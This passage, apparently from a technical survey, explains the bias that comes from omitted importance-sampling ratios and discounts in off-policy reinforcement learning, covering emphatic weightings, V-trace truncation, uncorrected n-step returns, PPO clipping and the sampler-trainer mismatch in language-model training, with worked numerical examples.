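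Degris and colleagues argued that the tabular results still give Off-PAC a principled design. They trained it and three other algorithms on data from a uniformly random policy in three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a pendulum and crossing a two-dimensional space with costly regions. Off-PAC had the best final performance in all three and was the only one that reliably learned to reach the goal in the last. The tests favoured Off-PAC in one respect, because the policy represented the state with ten overlapping grids of about 10 by 10 cells, so most updates affected only nearby states. Degris and colleagues suggested that such a local representation will probably be enough to make the approximation work.

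### Two states that look alike

*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) describes a task in which the semi-gradient fails even with exact action values. An episode starts in state s₀, where the action "up" leads to s₁ and "down" leads to s₂. The agent then acts once more, and the episode ends. The policy sees s₀ as the feature vector [1, 0] and both s₁ and s₂ as [0, 1], so it has to use the same action probabilities in those two states. The best action is up in s₁ and down in s₂.

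The behaviour policy goes up with probability 0.25 in every state. It therefore spends half its time in s₀, an eighth in s₁ and three eighths in s₂. The table's rewards for the best actions come from a version of the task with continuous actions, where the agent can earn up to 2 in s₁ and up to 1 in s₂.

| State | Features | Up | Down | Share of b's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | [1, 0] | go to s₁ | go to s₂ | 0.5 |
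| s₁ | [0, 1] | reward 2 | reward 0 | 0.125 |
| s₂ | [0, 1] | reward 0 | reward 1 | 0.375 |

Let x be the target policy's probability of going up in s₀, and y its probability of going up in the two states that look alike. Going up everywhere is best. It earns 2 per episode and gives J_b = 1.25. The semi-gradient's component for y is

y(1 − y) · (0.125 · 2 − 0.375 · 1) = −0.125 · y(1 − y),

which is negative for every y. The reward in s₁ is twice as large, but the data contain three times as many visits to s₂. So y falls. Once it drops below 1/3, s₂ is worth more than s₁, and x starts to fall too. The policy ends up going down everywhere, where it earns 1 per episode and J_b is 0.875.

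Imani and his co-authors started the policy close to the optimum, with x = y = 0.9, where these rewards give a return of 1.63 and a J_b of 1.08. Over 30 runs, the policy moved away from the optimum and ended up going down everywhere when trained with the semi-gradient, but ended up going up everywhere when trained with the true gradient. Results were similar for every step size they tried. Deterministic policy gradient (DPG), a widely used method for continuous actions that also omits the ∇Q term, failed in the same way in the continuous version.

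With these rewards, going down everywhere is also a local optimum of J_b, so an exact method that started there would stay there. The semi-gradient is at fault because it moves from the better optimum to the worse one.

As in Nota and Thomas's pessimal example, two states share a parameter but have opposite best actions, and weighting the states wrongly makes learning favour the wrong action. Here the weights are wrong because of how often the behaviour policy visits each state, not because of the discount factor.

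### Emphatic weightings

The true gradient of J_b has the same form as the semi-gradient, but with other weights on the states. Imani and colleagues prove that for any differentiable policy

∇J_b = Σₛ m(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a),

where the emphatic weighting m satisfies

m(s′) = d_b(s′) + γ Σₛ Pr_π(s′|s) m(s).

Here Pr_π(s′|s) is the probability that the target policy moves from s to s′ in one step. A state's weight is the fraction of time b spends in it, plus a discounted part of the weight of every state from which the target policy reaches it in one step. The derivation expands ∇Q step by step, as in the ordinary policy gradient theorem, but begins from every state b visits instead of only the start states.

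In the three-state task, the emphatic weight of s₀ is 0.5, and the task has no discounting within an episode. When x = 0.9, the other weights are

m(s₁) = 0.125 + 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.575

m(s₂) = 0.375 + 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.425.

The component for y becomes y(1 − y) · (0.575 · 2 − 0.425 · 1) = 0.725 · y(1 − y), so y now rises. The behaviour policy rarely visits s₁, but the target policy would go there nine times out of ten, and the value of going up in s₀ depends on what the target policy does in s₁.

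If b and π are the same policy in a continuing task, m(s) equals d_b(s)/(1 − γ), and the semi-gradient points in the right direction for J_b. The error therefore comes from the difference between the policies, and it tends to grow as learning moves π away from b.

Graves and colleagues also work out which objective the semi-gradient follows at a given moment. In the example, it equals the exact gradient of a weighted sum of state values, with weights of 0.5 on s₀, 0.5(0.25 − x) on s₁ and 0.5(x − 0.25) on s₂. At x = 0.9, the weight on s₁ is −0.325, so the update pushes the value of s₁ down. They say that the updates keep this weight negative, but that cannot hold throughout, because they also report that the policy eventually goes down in s₀, and once x is below 0.25, the weight on s₁ is positive and the weight on s₂ is negative.

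### Estimating the weights

An algorithm does not need a model of the environment to estimate m. It can keep a running total

Fₜ = iₜ + γ ρₜ₋₁ Fₜ₋₁

and multiply the update at step t by Fₜ and the current ratio. The number iₜ is the interest in the state, which says how much the designer cares about the value from that state onwards. Setting it to 1 at every step gives the gradient of J_b. Setting it to 1 at the first step of each episode and to 0 afterwards gives the gradient of the ordinary discounted return J_γ, and the running total becomes

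Fₜ = γᵗ · ρ₀ · … · ρₜ₋₁.

This weight is the missing outer discount, γᵗ, times the missing state correction, which is the product of the earlier importance-sampling ratios. When the data are on-policy, every ratio is 1 and only γᵗ is left, so Graves and colleagues recover Thomas's corrected actor-critic as a special case.

Maei had meanwhile published a fix in *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation* (2018). The algorithm uses the same running total, with the interest set to 1. Its actor follows the exact gradient on average. The algorithm needs about as much computation per step as an ordinary actor-critic, and it converges when the critic is linear.

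Both methods therefore multiply ratios over many steps, which adds variance. The running total also goes out of date because it contains ratios for older versions of the target policy. When Graves and his co-authors put two long chains of states before the states that look alike, the estimated weights did clearly worse than the exact ones, and results varied more from run to run.

One compromise is to mix the two weightings, giving a share η to the emphatic weighting and 1 − η to b's own. In the three-state task, with equal starting probabilities, η = 0.5 was enough to reach the optimum, and η = 0.25 came much closer to it than the semi-gradient did. This matches the result for the rewards in the table above, where the component for y at η = 0.5 is zero at the start and turns positive as soon as x rises.

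By the same calculation, the optimum attracts the policy only if η is above 0.125. In their pseudocode, Graves and colleagues suggest a default of 0.1, which would fail on their own counterexample. The default is low because the running total is noisy in longer tasks.

Their other remedy is to train a second network to predict the average of Fₜ in each state. It resembles the network Che and colleagues use to predict the average of γᵗ, but it learns from the previous state's prediction instead of from complete products, and it can also learn from stored data. If the network predicts the same number everywhere, the algorithm becomes the semi-gradient, so a poor fit brings back the original bias. This version did as well as Off-PAC or better in tests on two classic control tasks and an image-based one. But in the continuous-action version of the three-state task, the methods with estimated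 weights did not outperform DPG, although exact weights solved the problem.

### When the state weights do not matter

Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2021), in *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*, proved the theorem that Wang and colleagues use for tabular policies. It covers off-policy data too, because it applies to any update of the form

Σₛ dₜ(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a),

where the state weights dₜ can be almost anything and can change from one update to the next. With exact action values, no update lowers the value of any state. The condition that Wang and colleagues had to meet, that the step sizes times the weights sum to infinity in every state, is both necessary and sufficient for reaching the optimum.

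On this account, leaving out the earlier ratios can be an advantage. A robot that has learned to lift the light box almost every time rarely reaches the shelf, so the exact on-policy update there is close to zero. The old controller reached the shelf in half of its logged jobs, and an update weighted by those visits keeps improving q. Laroche and Tachet des Combes argue that guaranteeing the optimum requires some updates in states the current policy rarely visits. Their agent uses one policy to exploit what it knows and another to explore, and it learns from the data of both. It did much better than other actor-critic algorithms on small tasks that required long-range planning.

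The theorem justifies dropping only the earlier ratios, not the current or later ones, because its inner sum already weights actions correctly and uses the target policy's own values. The two-action example has a single state, so no parameters are shared between states, yet the uncorrected update still settles on the worse action.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes acknowledge that their guarantee does not extend to states that look alike. They conjecture that neural networks avoid the problem because they can represent many different behaviours, and they support this with a test on one simple environment. Graves and colleagues give a more precise version of the argument. If a policy is flexible enough that every state's contribution to the update reaches zero, the weighted sum of those contributions is zero whatever the weights are, so semi-gradient and true-gradient updates can both stop at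 that policy.

But neither argument shows that training will reach such a point. PPO did badly when the reward changed sign late in the episode, even though its network received the time step as an input. So the fact that a network can separate two states is only weak evidence that it will do so during training.

Omitting the state correction can also bias PPO, even though PPO is nearly on-policy. After the first pass over a batch, the data come from a slightly older policy. PPO corrects for the change in action probabilities but not for the change in which states the policy visits. *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) studies a family of updates ranging from PPO's to a fully corrected one. According to its analysis, the correction can help consistently only if the reward is decided late in the episode and depends on what happened earlier. In scheduling tasks where it was hard to tell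 which decisions had earned the reward, a short period of correction at the start of training sped up learning when PPO reused its early data heavily. Correcting throughout training, or where PPO's limit on the ratios already contained the bias, made no difference or made the results worse.

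## Partial corrections and the policies they favour

Most off-policy algorithms correct only partially, for example by capping the importance ratios or by using only the current step's ratio instead of the full product. For many of these corrections, one can work out which policy the learner evaluates, or how far its objective can be from the true one.

### Truncated ratios

IMPALA is a training system in which many machines run copies of the policy and send their experience to a central learner. By the time the learner uses the data, its own policy is several updates ahead of the copies, so the data are slightly off-policy. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, corrected for this lag with V-trace, which trains the critic towards the target

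V(Sₜ) + Σₖ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · (wₜ · … · wₖ₋₁) · uₖ · δₖ.

The sum runs over the steps k ≥ t, and δₖ = Rₖ + γV(Sₖ₊₁) − V(Sₖ) is the critic's error at step k. The weights uₖ = min(c, ρₖ) and wₖ = min(c′, ρₖ) are importance ratios truncated at c and c′, where c′ ≤ c.

The critic stops changing when uₖδₖ averages zero in every state. The behaviour policy takes action a with probability b(a|s), and b(a|s) times min(c, π(a|s)/b(a|s)) is min(c·b(a|s), π(a|s)). The condition is therefore

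Σₐ min(c·b(a|s), π(a|s)) · (R + γV(s′) − V(s)) = 0,

where R and s′ are the reward and next state that follow a, averaged over chance outcomes. Dividing by the sum of the weights turns them into the probabilities of a policy:

π_c(a|s) = min(c·b(a|s), π(a|s)) / Σₐ′ min(c·b(a′|s), π(a′|s)).

The condition then means that V(s) is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state when π_c chooses the action. So the critic learns the value of π_c, a policy between the behaviour policy and the target policy. The weights wₖ do not affect this result, because they multiply errors that already average zero, but they do change how fast the critic converges. Espeholt and colleagues prove that the fixed point is unique and that the tabular algorithm converges to it.

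In the earlier one-step task, action a₁ gives a reward of 1, a₂ gives a reward of 2, and the behaviour policy picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose the target policy picks them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9.

| Truncation level c | min(c·b, π) for a₁ and a₂ | π_c | Value the critic learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 9 or more | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 (exact) |

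At c = 1, the critic evaluates a policy that chooses at random. Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* that this remains true however extreme the two opposite preferences become, even with unlimited data.

The bias disappears, however, if the target policy always takes the same action in a given state and the behaviour policy sometimes takes it too. Only one of the weights is then above zero, so π_c equals π. For example, the warehouse robot's old controller lifted the heavy box on a tenth of its visits to the shelf. If the target policy lifts it half of the time, V-trace at c = 1 evaluates a policy that lifts it a sixth of the time. It therefore estimates the value of driving on from the dock as 0.5, less than that of the light box. The estimate rises above 1 once the target policy lifts the heavy box more than 80% of the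 time, and it approaches the correct value of 3 as that probability approaches 1. In practice, IMPALA's policy may never become that close to deterministic, because IMPALA can add a bonus for keeping the policy random.

Later work has applied the theorem to other estimators. *Behaviour Policy Optimization* (2025) uses truncated ratios in a return estimator for algorithms such as PPO and finds that the two truncation levels have the same separate roles. *Align and Filter* (2026) builds on the theorem in its analysis of training with delayed data. *Off-policy Learning with Excursion Policies* (2026) shows that α-trace, which replaces each ratio ρ with (1 − α) + αρ, is V-trace with a mixture of π and b as the target policy. In the example, α = 0.5 and c = 1 would give a policy that picks a₂ a sixth of the time, because the mixing and the truncation both move it towards b.

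### What truncation does to the actor

V-trace uses the truncated ratio in the policy update as well:

uₜ · ∇log π(Aₜ|Sₜ) · (Rₜ + γvₜ₊₁ − V(Sₜ)),

where vₜ₊₁ is the V-trace target for the next state. This update has no ratios for earlier actions, so the states keep b's weights. It also has no outer discount. Espeholt and colleagues write the exact on-policy gradient with the factor γᵗ, then describe the usual implementation, which averages over visited states without it.

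Schmitt and his co-authors argue that truncation can also lead the actor to the wrong policy. Truncation has the same effect as multiplying each action value by min(1, c·b/π), which shrinks the values of actions that the target policy takes much more often than b does. If the best action's value shrinks enough, another action looks better. They prove that the V-trace policy gradient does not always reach a local optimum, even with the optimal value function.

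The two-action task shows how this can happen. Let p be the target policy's probability of a₁. Without a baseline, the expected update at c = 1 is p(0.8 − p) for p below 0.9, and negative above that. The policy settles at p = 0.8 and earns 1.2, barely more than the 1.18 it would earn without ratios. At c = 3 it settles at p = 0.4, and at c = 5 and above it learns to take a₂ every time.

Schmitt and colleagues leave out the baseline to simplify their formulas, but including it changes the result here. A baseline contributes zero on average only if the importance ratio is exact, not truncated. If the critic has converged and the actor subtracts the critic's value, the expected update becomes −m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂), where m₁ and m₂ are the truncated weights of the two actions. This is negative for every p strictly between 0 and 1, so the policy moves to a₂ at any truncation level. Truncation now shrinks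 advantages instead of values, which cannot change an advantage's sign. With more states, the advantages may be wrong, because the critic evaluates later behaviour under π_c.

### The IMPALA ablation

Espeholt and colleagues compared V-trace with two simpler methods on five tasks in DeepMind Lab, a set of simulated 3D environments. One method had no off-policy correction, and the other, one-step importance sampling, multiplied each policy update by the importance ratio for the current action but trained the critic without ratios. They truncated all ratios at 1, which had worked better than 10 or 100. To make the data more off-policy, they repeated the comparison with half of each batch drawn from a replay buffer. The table gives final returns without and with replay, averaged over the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings.

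| Task | No correction | One-step | V-trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water maze | 40.3 / 35.0 | 51.8 / 54.7 | 46.8 / 47.1 |
| Keys and doors | 29.1 / 21.1 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 32.9 / 35.8 |
| Laser tag | 5.0 / 2.8 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 31.3 / 34.5 |
| Goal locations | 94.9 / 85.0 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 229.2 / 250.8 |
| Seek and avoid | 16.1 / 11.2 | 43.7 / 41.6 | 43.8 / 46.9 |

Most of the benefit comes from the current ratio. Adding it to the policy update more than doubled the return on the last three tasks, even without replay. Also correcting the critic, as V-trace does, made little consistent difference without replay, but with replay V-trace beat the one-step method on four of the five tasks. On all five tasks, replay improved V-trace and made the uncorrected version worse.

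The later ratios mattered most for the warehouse robot because the old controller behaved very differently from the policy the robot should learn. IMPALA's copies, by contrast, lag by only a few updates, so the actions they take later in an episode are close to what the learner's policy would do. The ablation therefore measures how much these corrections help with slightly stale data, and is only weak evidence about logs from an unrelated policy. The small differences are also uncertain, since each number averages only three selected runs.

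Schmitt and colleagues used data that was further off-policy. On DMLab-30, a suite of 30 such tasks, their agent learned well when seven eighths of each batch came from replay and the rest was new, but its performance dropped significantly when everything came from replay. They attribute the drop to truncation bias, and prove that enough on-policy data restores the right ranking of actions in a tabular policy. In the two-action task without a baseline, more than four ninths of the batch must be on-policy. One eighth was sufficient in the experiments, which suggests that the bias there was milder or that something else was going wrong. Raising the truncation level did not solve the problem, but because this increases the variance as well as reducing the bias, the result does not show which explanation is right.

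Several agents with different hyperparameters then learned from one shared buffer. Without further precautions, this did worse than using no replay. It worked well once the learner ignored data from any state in which π and π_c differed too much. The filter compares the whole policies in a state, not just the action taken, because rejecting samples by their action would introduce a new bias.

### Uncorrected multi-step returns

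Some algorithms omit the later ratios altogether and still learn well. The main examples come from Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best possible behaviour by moving Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) towards Rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a). This one-step target needs no importance ratio, since the update takes the first action as given and the maximum chooses the next one. The n-step version uses n recorded rewards before it turns to the forecast:

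Rₜ + γRₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊ₙ, a).

The behaviour policy b chose the n − 1 actions after Aₜ, and the target includes their rewards without correction. If b never changes, exact updates converge to the value of a policy that alternates between following b for n − 1 steps and making one optimal choice.

For the robot with γ = 1, the estimated value of driving on depends on the length n of the return. With n = 2, the only recorded action after the dock is the one in the aisle, where all actions lead to the shelf, so driving on has its correct value of 3. With n = 3, the target also includes what the old controller did at the shelf, and the value falls to 0.3.

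Peng's Q(λ) averages returns of all lengths, giving length n the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. Kozuno, Tang and colleagues proved in *Revisiting Peng's Q(λ) for Modern Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, with a fixed behaviour policy b, the method converges to the value of the best policy of the form λb + (1 − λ)π. At every step, such a policy follows b with probability λ and otherwise follows π, which can be any policy. The best one lifts the heavy box with probability 1 − 0.9λ, so driving on is worth 3 − 2.7λ, and the robot makes the right choice at the dock only if λ is below about 0.74.

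This bias comes with faster learning and less sensitivity to errors in the updates. Each exact update shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γλ). At γ = 0.99, this factor is 0.99 for λ = 0 and 0.91 for λ = 0.9, so halving the error takes about 69 updates at λ = 0 and about 7 at λ = 0.9. The effect of errors in the updates scales with (1 − γλ)/(1 − γ)², which is about nine times smaller at λ = 0.9 than at λ = 0.

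Kozuno and colleagues also show that the bias is only temporary if the behaviour policy moves quickly enough towards the current greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value. In their analysis, the behaviour policy mixes in a share α of the greedy policy after each update. If α is at least 1 − λ and the updates are exact, the algorithm converges to the optimal policy. This result does not cover learning from a fixed log, because the policy that generated the data never changes.

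### When omitting the later ratios helps

The clearest evidence comes from experiments with replay buffers. In *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) enlarged the buffer from 1 million to 10 million steps for two agents that play Atari games. DQN (deep Q-network), which uses one-step targets, improved by 0.1%. Rainbow, which adds several components to DQN, improved by 28.7%. The researchers then added these components to DQN and removed them from Rainbow, one at a time. Only uncorrected 3-step returns made the difference. DQN benefited from the larger buffer once they were added, and Rainbow no longer did once they were removed.

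A larger buffer contains older data, so the uncorrected returns should have become more biased. Lower variance explains part of the gain, because a large buffer reduces the extra noise of multi-step returns. When Fedus and colleagues made the games less random, the gain shrank but did not disappear. They also tested whether the smaller weight on the forecast, γⁿ instead of γ, explained the gain, but giving DQN the same smaller weight in a one-step target did not help.

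Older data did hurt performance in their experiments, however. With the buffer fixed at 1 million steps, Rainbow's median score fell by 57% when the oldest data came from 2.5 million updates ago instead of 250,000, and rose by 17% when it came from 25,000 updates ago. Changing the age also changed how often the agent learned from each step, so staleness may not explain the whole effect. In two games with rare rewards, older data helped at the largest buffer size, perhaps because only the older policies had found the reward.

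Uncorrected n-step returns helped even when agents learned from fixed logs. Fedus and colleagues trained agents on everything another DQN agent had recorded during its own training, and values of n above 1 did better than n = 1. This is consistent with the theory. The recording agent had been improving throughout, and a 3-step return includes only two uncorrected actions, so the benefit of spreading reward information faster could outweigh a small bias.

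Kozuno and colleagues observed both sides of the trade-off in a small test. The agent moves down a binary tree with a reward of 1 at the far left and 0.5 at the far right, and the behaviour policy goes right 70% of the time. In shallow trees, corrected methods found the better reward, while Peng's Q(λ) with λ = 1 did worse as the depth grew. In deep trees, Peng's Q(λ) was the only method that learned anything, although it learned to collect the smaller reward. With ten decisions, the behaviour policy takes the path to the better reward in only about six of every million episodes.

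When used to train the critic of TD3 on simulated robots, Peng's Q(λ) was consistently among the best two methods, and it was the best on every sparse-reward task shown. Retrace, which truncates the ratios that carry later errors back, has a stronger theoretical guarantee because it still converges to the right values for any behaviour policy, but it generally did much worse. It had little multi-step information to learn from, because when a target policy picks a single action from a continuous range, the recorded action almost never matches it exactly, and Retrace then ignores everything after the first step.

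Recent work tries to reduce the bias while keeping the speed. *Gated Q-learning* (2026) notes that agents in the DQN family still commonly use uncorrected n-step returns, and proposes a way to control how much off-policy error enters the return. In *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem and Ghogho (2026) describe the bias as pessimistic because poor recorded actions pull values down, and more so over longer horizons. Their method penalises underestimates more than overestimates, with a weight of τ = 0.8 against 0.2. Across 27 manipulation and navigation tasks, it was competitive with a recent alternative.

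For the robot's 3-step return, τ = 0.8 would raise the value of driving on from 0.3 to 0.92, just below the light box's 1. A τ above about 0.82 would raise it past 1. Raising τ is risky when outcomes are random, because a high return may then reflect luck instead of good later actions.

### Surrogates that leave out the state ratio

TRPO and PPO keep their data nearly on-policy by limiting how far the target policy may move from b, the policy that collected the latest batch. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an exact identity for the discounted return:

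J_γ(π) = J_γ(b) + Σₛ d_π(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A_b(s, a).

Here A_b is the advantage under b, and d_π is the discounted state distribution of the new policy, which the algorithm cannot sample without running that policy. TRPO replaces d_π with d_b:

L(π) = J_γ(b) + Σₛ d_b(s) Σₐ π(a|s) A_b(s, a).

The algorithm weights each advantage by π(a|s)/b(a|s) to estimate L from b's data. The surrogate includes the ratio for the current action but omits the state ratio d_π/d_b. PPO's surrogate has the same structure before clipping.

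At π = b the two state distributions are equal, so L has the same gradient as J_γ and the omission introduces no bias on the first small step. In the earlier example of two states that look alike, it did introduce bias because b was a fixed and very different policy. This argument requires discounted state weights. Implementations that count all visits equally have the bias of the discount-dropped update from the start.

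For larger steps, Schulman and colleagues prove that

J_γ(π) ≥ L(π) − 4εγα²/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest absolute advantage and α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. An update that raises L by more than the penalty must improve the true return.

At γ = 0.99, the penalty is 39,600εα². The surrogate can rise by at most 2εα/(1 − γ) = 200εα, because the state weights sum to 100 and a change of α can raise the average advantage in a state by at most 2εα. The bound can therefore guarantee an improvement only if α is below 1/198, or about 0.005. A policy that moves 1% of its probability to another action in some state is outside this range.

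Practical updates are much larger. If every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the range commonly used for clipping in PPO, α can be as large as 0.1. The penalty is then 396ε. But L and J_γ can each change by at most 20ε from their starting values, so they can differ by at most 40ε whatever the state distributions are. At this step size the bound is therefore uninformative, and it could not guarantee an improvement for any discount factor above about 0.83.

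Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical penalty would make the steps very small. TRPO instead limits the KL divergence, another measure of how much two policies differ, and averages it over states because a separate limit for every state is impractical. The theorem motivates this limit but does not apply to it. The bound does not show how often the worst case occurs, but TRPO's good results at larger steps are evidence that it is rare.

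Older data weaken the guarantee further. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) adapts the bound to replay-buffer data by replacing α² with the product of the new policy's distance from the current policy and its distance from the policy that collected the data. Shrinking the step reduces only the first distance. By the same calculation as before, if the data come from a policy more than about 0.005 away, the bound cannot certify a step of any size at γ = 0.99. This is expected, because omitting the state ratio now biases even the initial gradient.

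New algorithms still start from the trade-off between a small policy change and an omitted state ratio. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves out the state ratio, shows that a KL term bounds the resulting bias, and adds that term to the objective as a penalty. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) begins from the TRPO bound. *Multi-Step Likelihood-Ratio Correction for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which concerns language models, restores part of the missing correction by including a chosen number of additional ratios. The method's bias falls as more ratios are added, but the paper recommends longer corrections only when the two policies are close.

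### Clipping is not truncation

Truncation caps a sample's weight but keeps the sample in the update, whereas PPO's clipping can remove its contribution entirely. For each sample with ratio ρ and advantage A, PPO maximises the smaller of ρA and the same product with ρ clipped to the range from 0.8 to 1.2. When the clipped product is smaller, it doesn't depend on the policy, so its gradient is zero. The table shows the weight each method gives to the product of the score and the advantage.

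| Ratio | Advantage | No truncation | Truncated at 1 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | positive | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | negative | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | negative | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

PPO ignores a sample once the policy has moved far enough in the direction of that sample's update. If the policy has moved the opposite way, PPO keeps the sample's full weight, so a large ratio with a negative advantage can still produce a very large update.

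Clipping also does not keep all ratios inside the range. In the two-action task, suppose PPO starts from the behaviour policy and makes many passes over a large batch. It stops learning from samples of a₂ once that action's probability exceeds 0.12. But samples of a₁ have a negative advantage, so they keep lowering that action's probability until its ratio reaches 0.8. The policy ends at 0.72 for a₁ and 0.28 for a₂, where the ratio for a₂ is 2.8 and the distance from b is 0.18.

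If PPO collects new data for each batch, every batch can reduce the probability of a₁ by another fifth, and after three batches the policy prefers a₂. With one fixed log, PPO leaves the probability of a₁ at 0.72 and earns 1.28. V-trace with an accurate baseline would continue to the optimum of 2 on the same log, because its truncated samples keep contributing to the gradient.

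## Missing importance sampling in the training of language models

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software samples the next token from these probabilities. The model is therefore a policy, with the prefix (the prompt plus the tokens written so far) as its state and the next token as its action. An episode is one response. In much current training, the only reward comes at the end, for example 1 if a program finds the final answer correct and 0 otherwise.

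Reinforcement learning for language models usually uses a discount factor γ of 1. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, by Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), for example, the objective is the expected undiscounted reward of a response, and its gradient multiplies each token's score by that reward. The outer discount is then 1 at every step, so leaving it out changes nothing, though it would bias the gradient if γ were below 1.

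The missing importance ratios remain a problem in GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that keeps PPO's clipped surrogate but needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and uses each response's reward minus the group average as the advantage of every token in that response.

The exact correction is easy to write down for text because only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, whereas a robot can often reach the same state by several routes. The product of the importance ratios for those tokens therefore equals the probability of the prefix under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. However, a single network computes the next-token probabilities for every prefix, so the guarantees for tabular policies do not apply.

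### Why sampler and trainer disagree

Most systems run two programs on the same weights. A fast inference engine, the sampler, writes the responses, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, pointed out that this makes the sampler the behaviour policy and the trainer the target policy. For certain tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0.

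Much of the disagreement comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which numbers are added can change their sum. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in a 4-bit format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The sampler handles one token at a time and the trainer a whole response at once, so they may add the same numbers in different orders. In 2025, He and Thinking Machines Lab published routines whose results do not depend on how many inputs the hardware processes together, but such routines take a lot of engineering and use the hardware less efficiently.

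Mixture-of-experts models enlarge these differences. They send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts, and a tiny rounding difference can change which experts are used. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the two programs' outputs on the same text. In an ordinary model, the differences were small and consistent with rounding. In a mixture-of-experts model, a few differences were very large, and large differences were more common when the programs had used different experts in more layers.

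Other differences come from the sampler's weights. Engineers often quantise them, storing each in 8 or even 4 bits for speed. In asynchronous training, the sampler also keeps generating text with old weights while the trainer updates its own. Even without this delay, taking several updates on one batch makes the later ones off-policy. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, therefore distinguishes three policies: the one that generated the data, a reference policy for clipping, and the one being trained.

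Importance ratios need the true probability with which the sampler drew each token, which some systems do not record. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), lists several ways to lose it. The sampler may exclude unlikely tokens but report the probabilities from before the exclusion. Converting a response to text and back may split it into different tokens. Discarding responses by their reward, or postponing long ones, also changes which responses reach the trainer, and ratios between token probabilities cannot correct for that.

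### How a small gap adds up

Li and colleagues measured a gap of about 0.02 nats (natural-log units) per token with an 8-bit sampler, which is a difference of about 2% in probability. Over a long response, the gaps added up to 8.9 nats, or a factor of about 7,300. They add up instead of canceling out because the sampler is more likely to draw tokens whose probability it overstates.

Even gaps that are mostly random build up across tokens. This would happen, for example, if the logarithm of each token's importance ratio varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02 and a mean just below zero, so that the ratio averaged exactly 1.

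| Tokens in the response | Median ratio for the whole response | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1.8% |
| 30,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0006% |

The last column is the effective sample size as a fraction of the actual number of responses, calculated as one divided by the average squared ratio. A thousand weighted responses of 10,000 tokens each carry about as much information as 18 unweighted ones.

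Real gaps vary more from token to token. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average gap in Qwen3-1.7B was small, but that some tokens had gaps of almost one nat. In a larger model, the sampler continued "The problem states" with "that", but the trainer's most likely next token was a colon followed by a line break.

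### What each ratio leaves uncorrected

When the reward comes only at the end, the exact update multiplies every token's score by the importance ratio for the whole response, which is the product of the per-token ratios. The earlier ratios correct for the prefix, the current one for the token, and the later ones for the completion, so a product that omits any of these ratios leaves out part of the correction.

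| Weight on a token's score | Corrects for | Leaves uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | prefix, token and completion |
| Ratio for that token | choice of token | prefix and completion |
| Product up to that token | prefix and choice of token | completion |
| Product over the whole response | all three | nothing |

If the importance ratio for a token leaves out the tokens after it, the update can favour the wrong token. Suppose that after the first token A, the sampler reaches a correct answer 40% of the time, while the trainer's policy would do so 80% of the time. After B, both succeed 60% of the time. With only the first token's ratio, A appears to be worth 0.4 and B 0.6, so the update favours B. The ratio for the whole response doubles the weight of correct answers after A. This raises A's value to the correct 0.8, and the update then favours A.

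Stale data is more likely than rounding to produce such a large difference. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Zheng and co-authors that the token-level objective approximates the whole-response one only if both the numerical gap and the staleness are small. According to Qi and colleagues, earlier work had found that token ratios prolonged training without fully stabilising it, while training with whole-response ratios was more stable but slow because of their variance.

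GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) instead weights the whole response by the geometric mean of its token ratios, which is the T-th root of their product for a response of T tokens. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that without the root, a few tokens could make the ratio fluctuate dramatically, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping ranges. *HISPO* (2026) writes out the gradient and shows that every token in an unclipped response receives this same weight.

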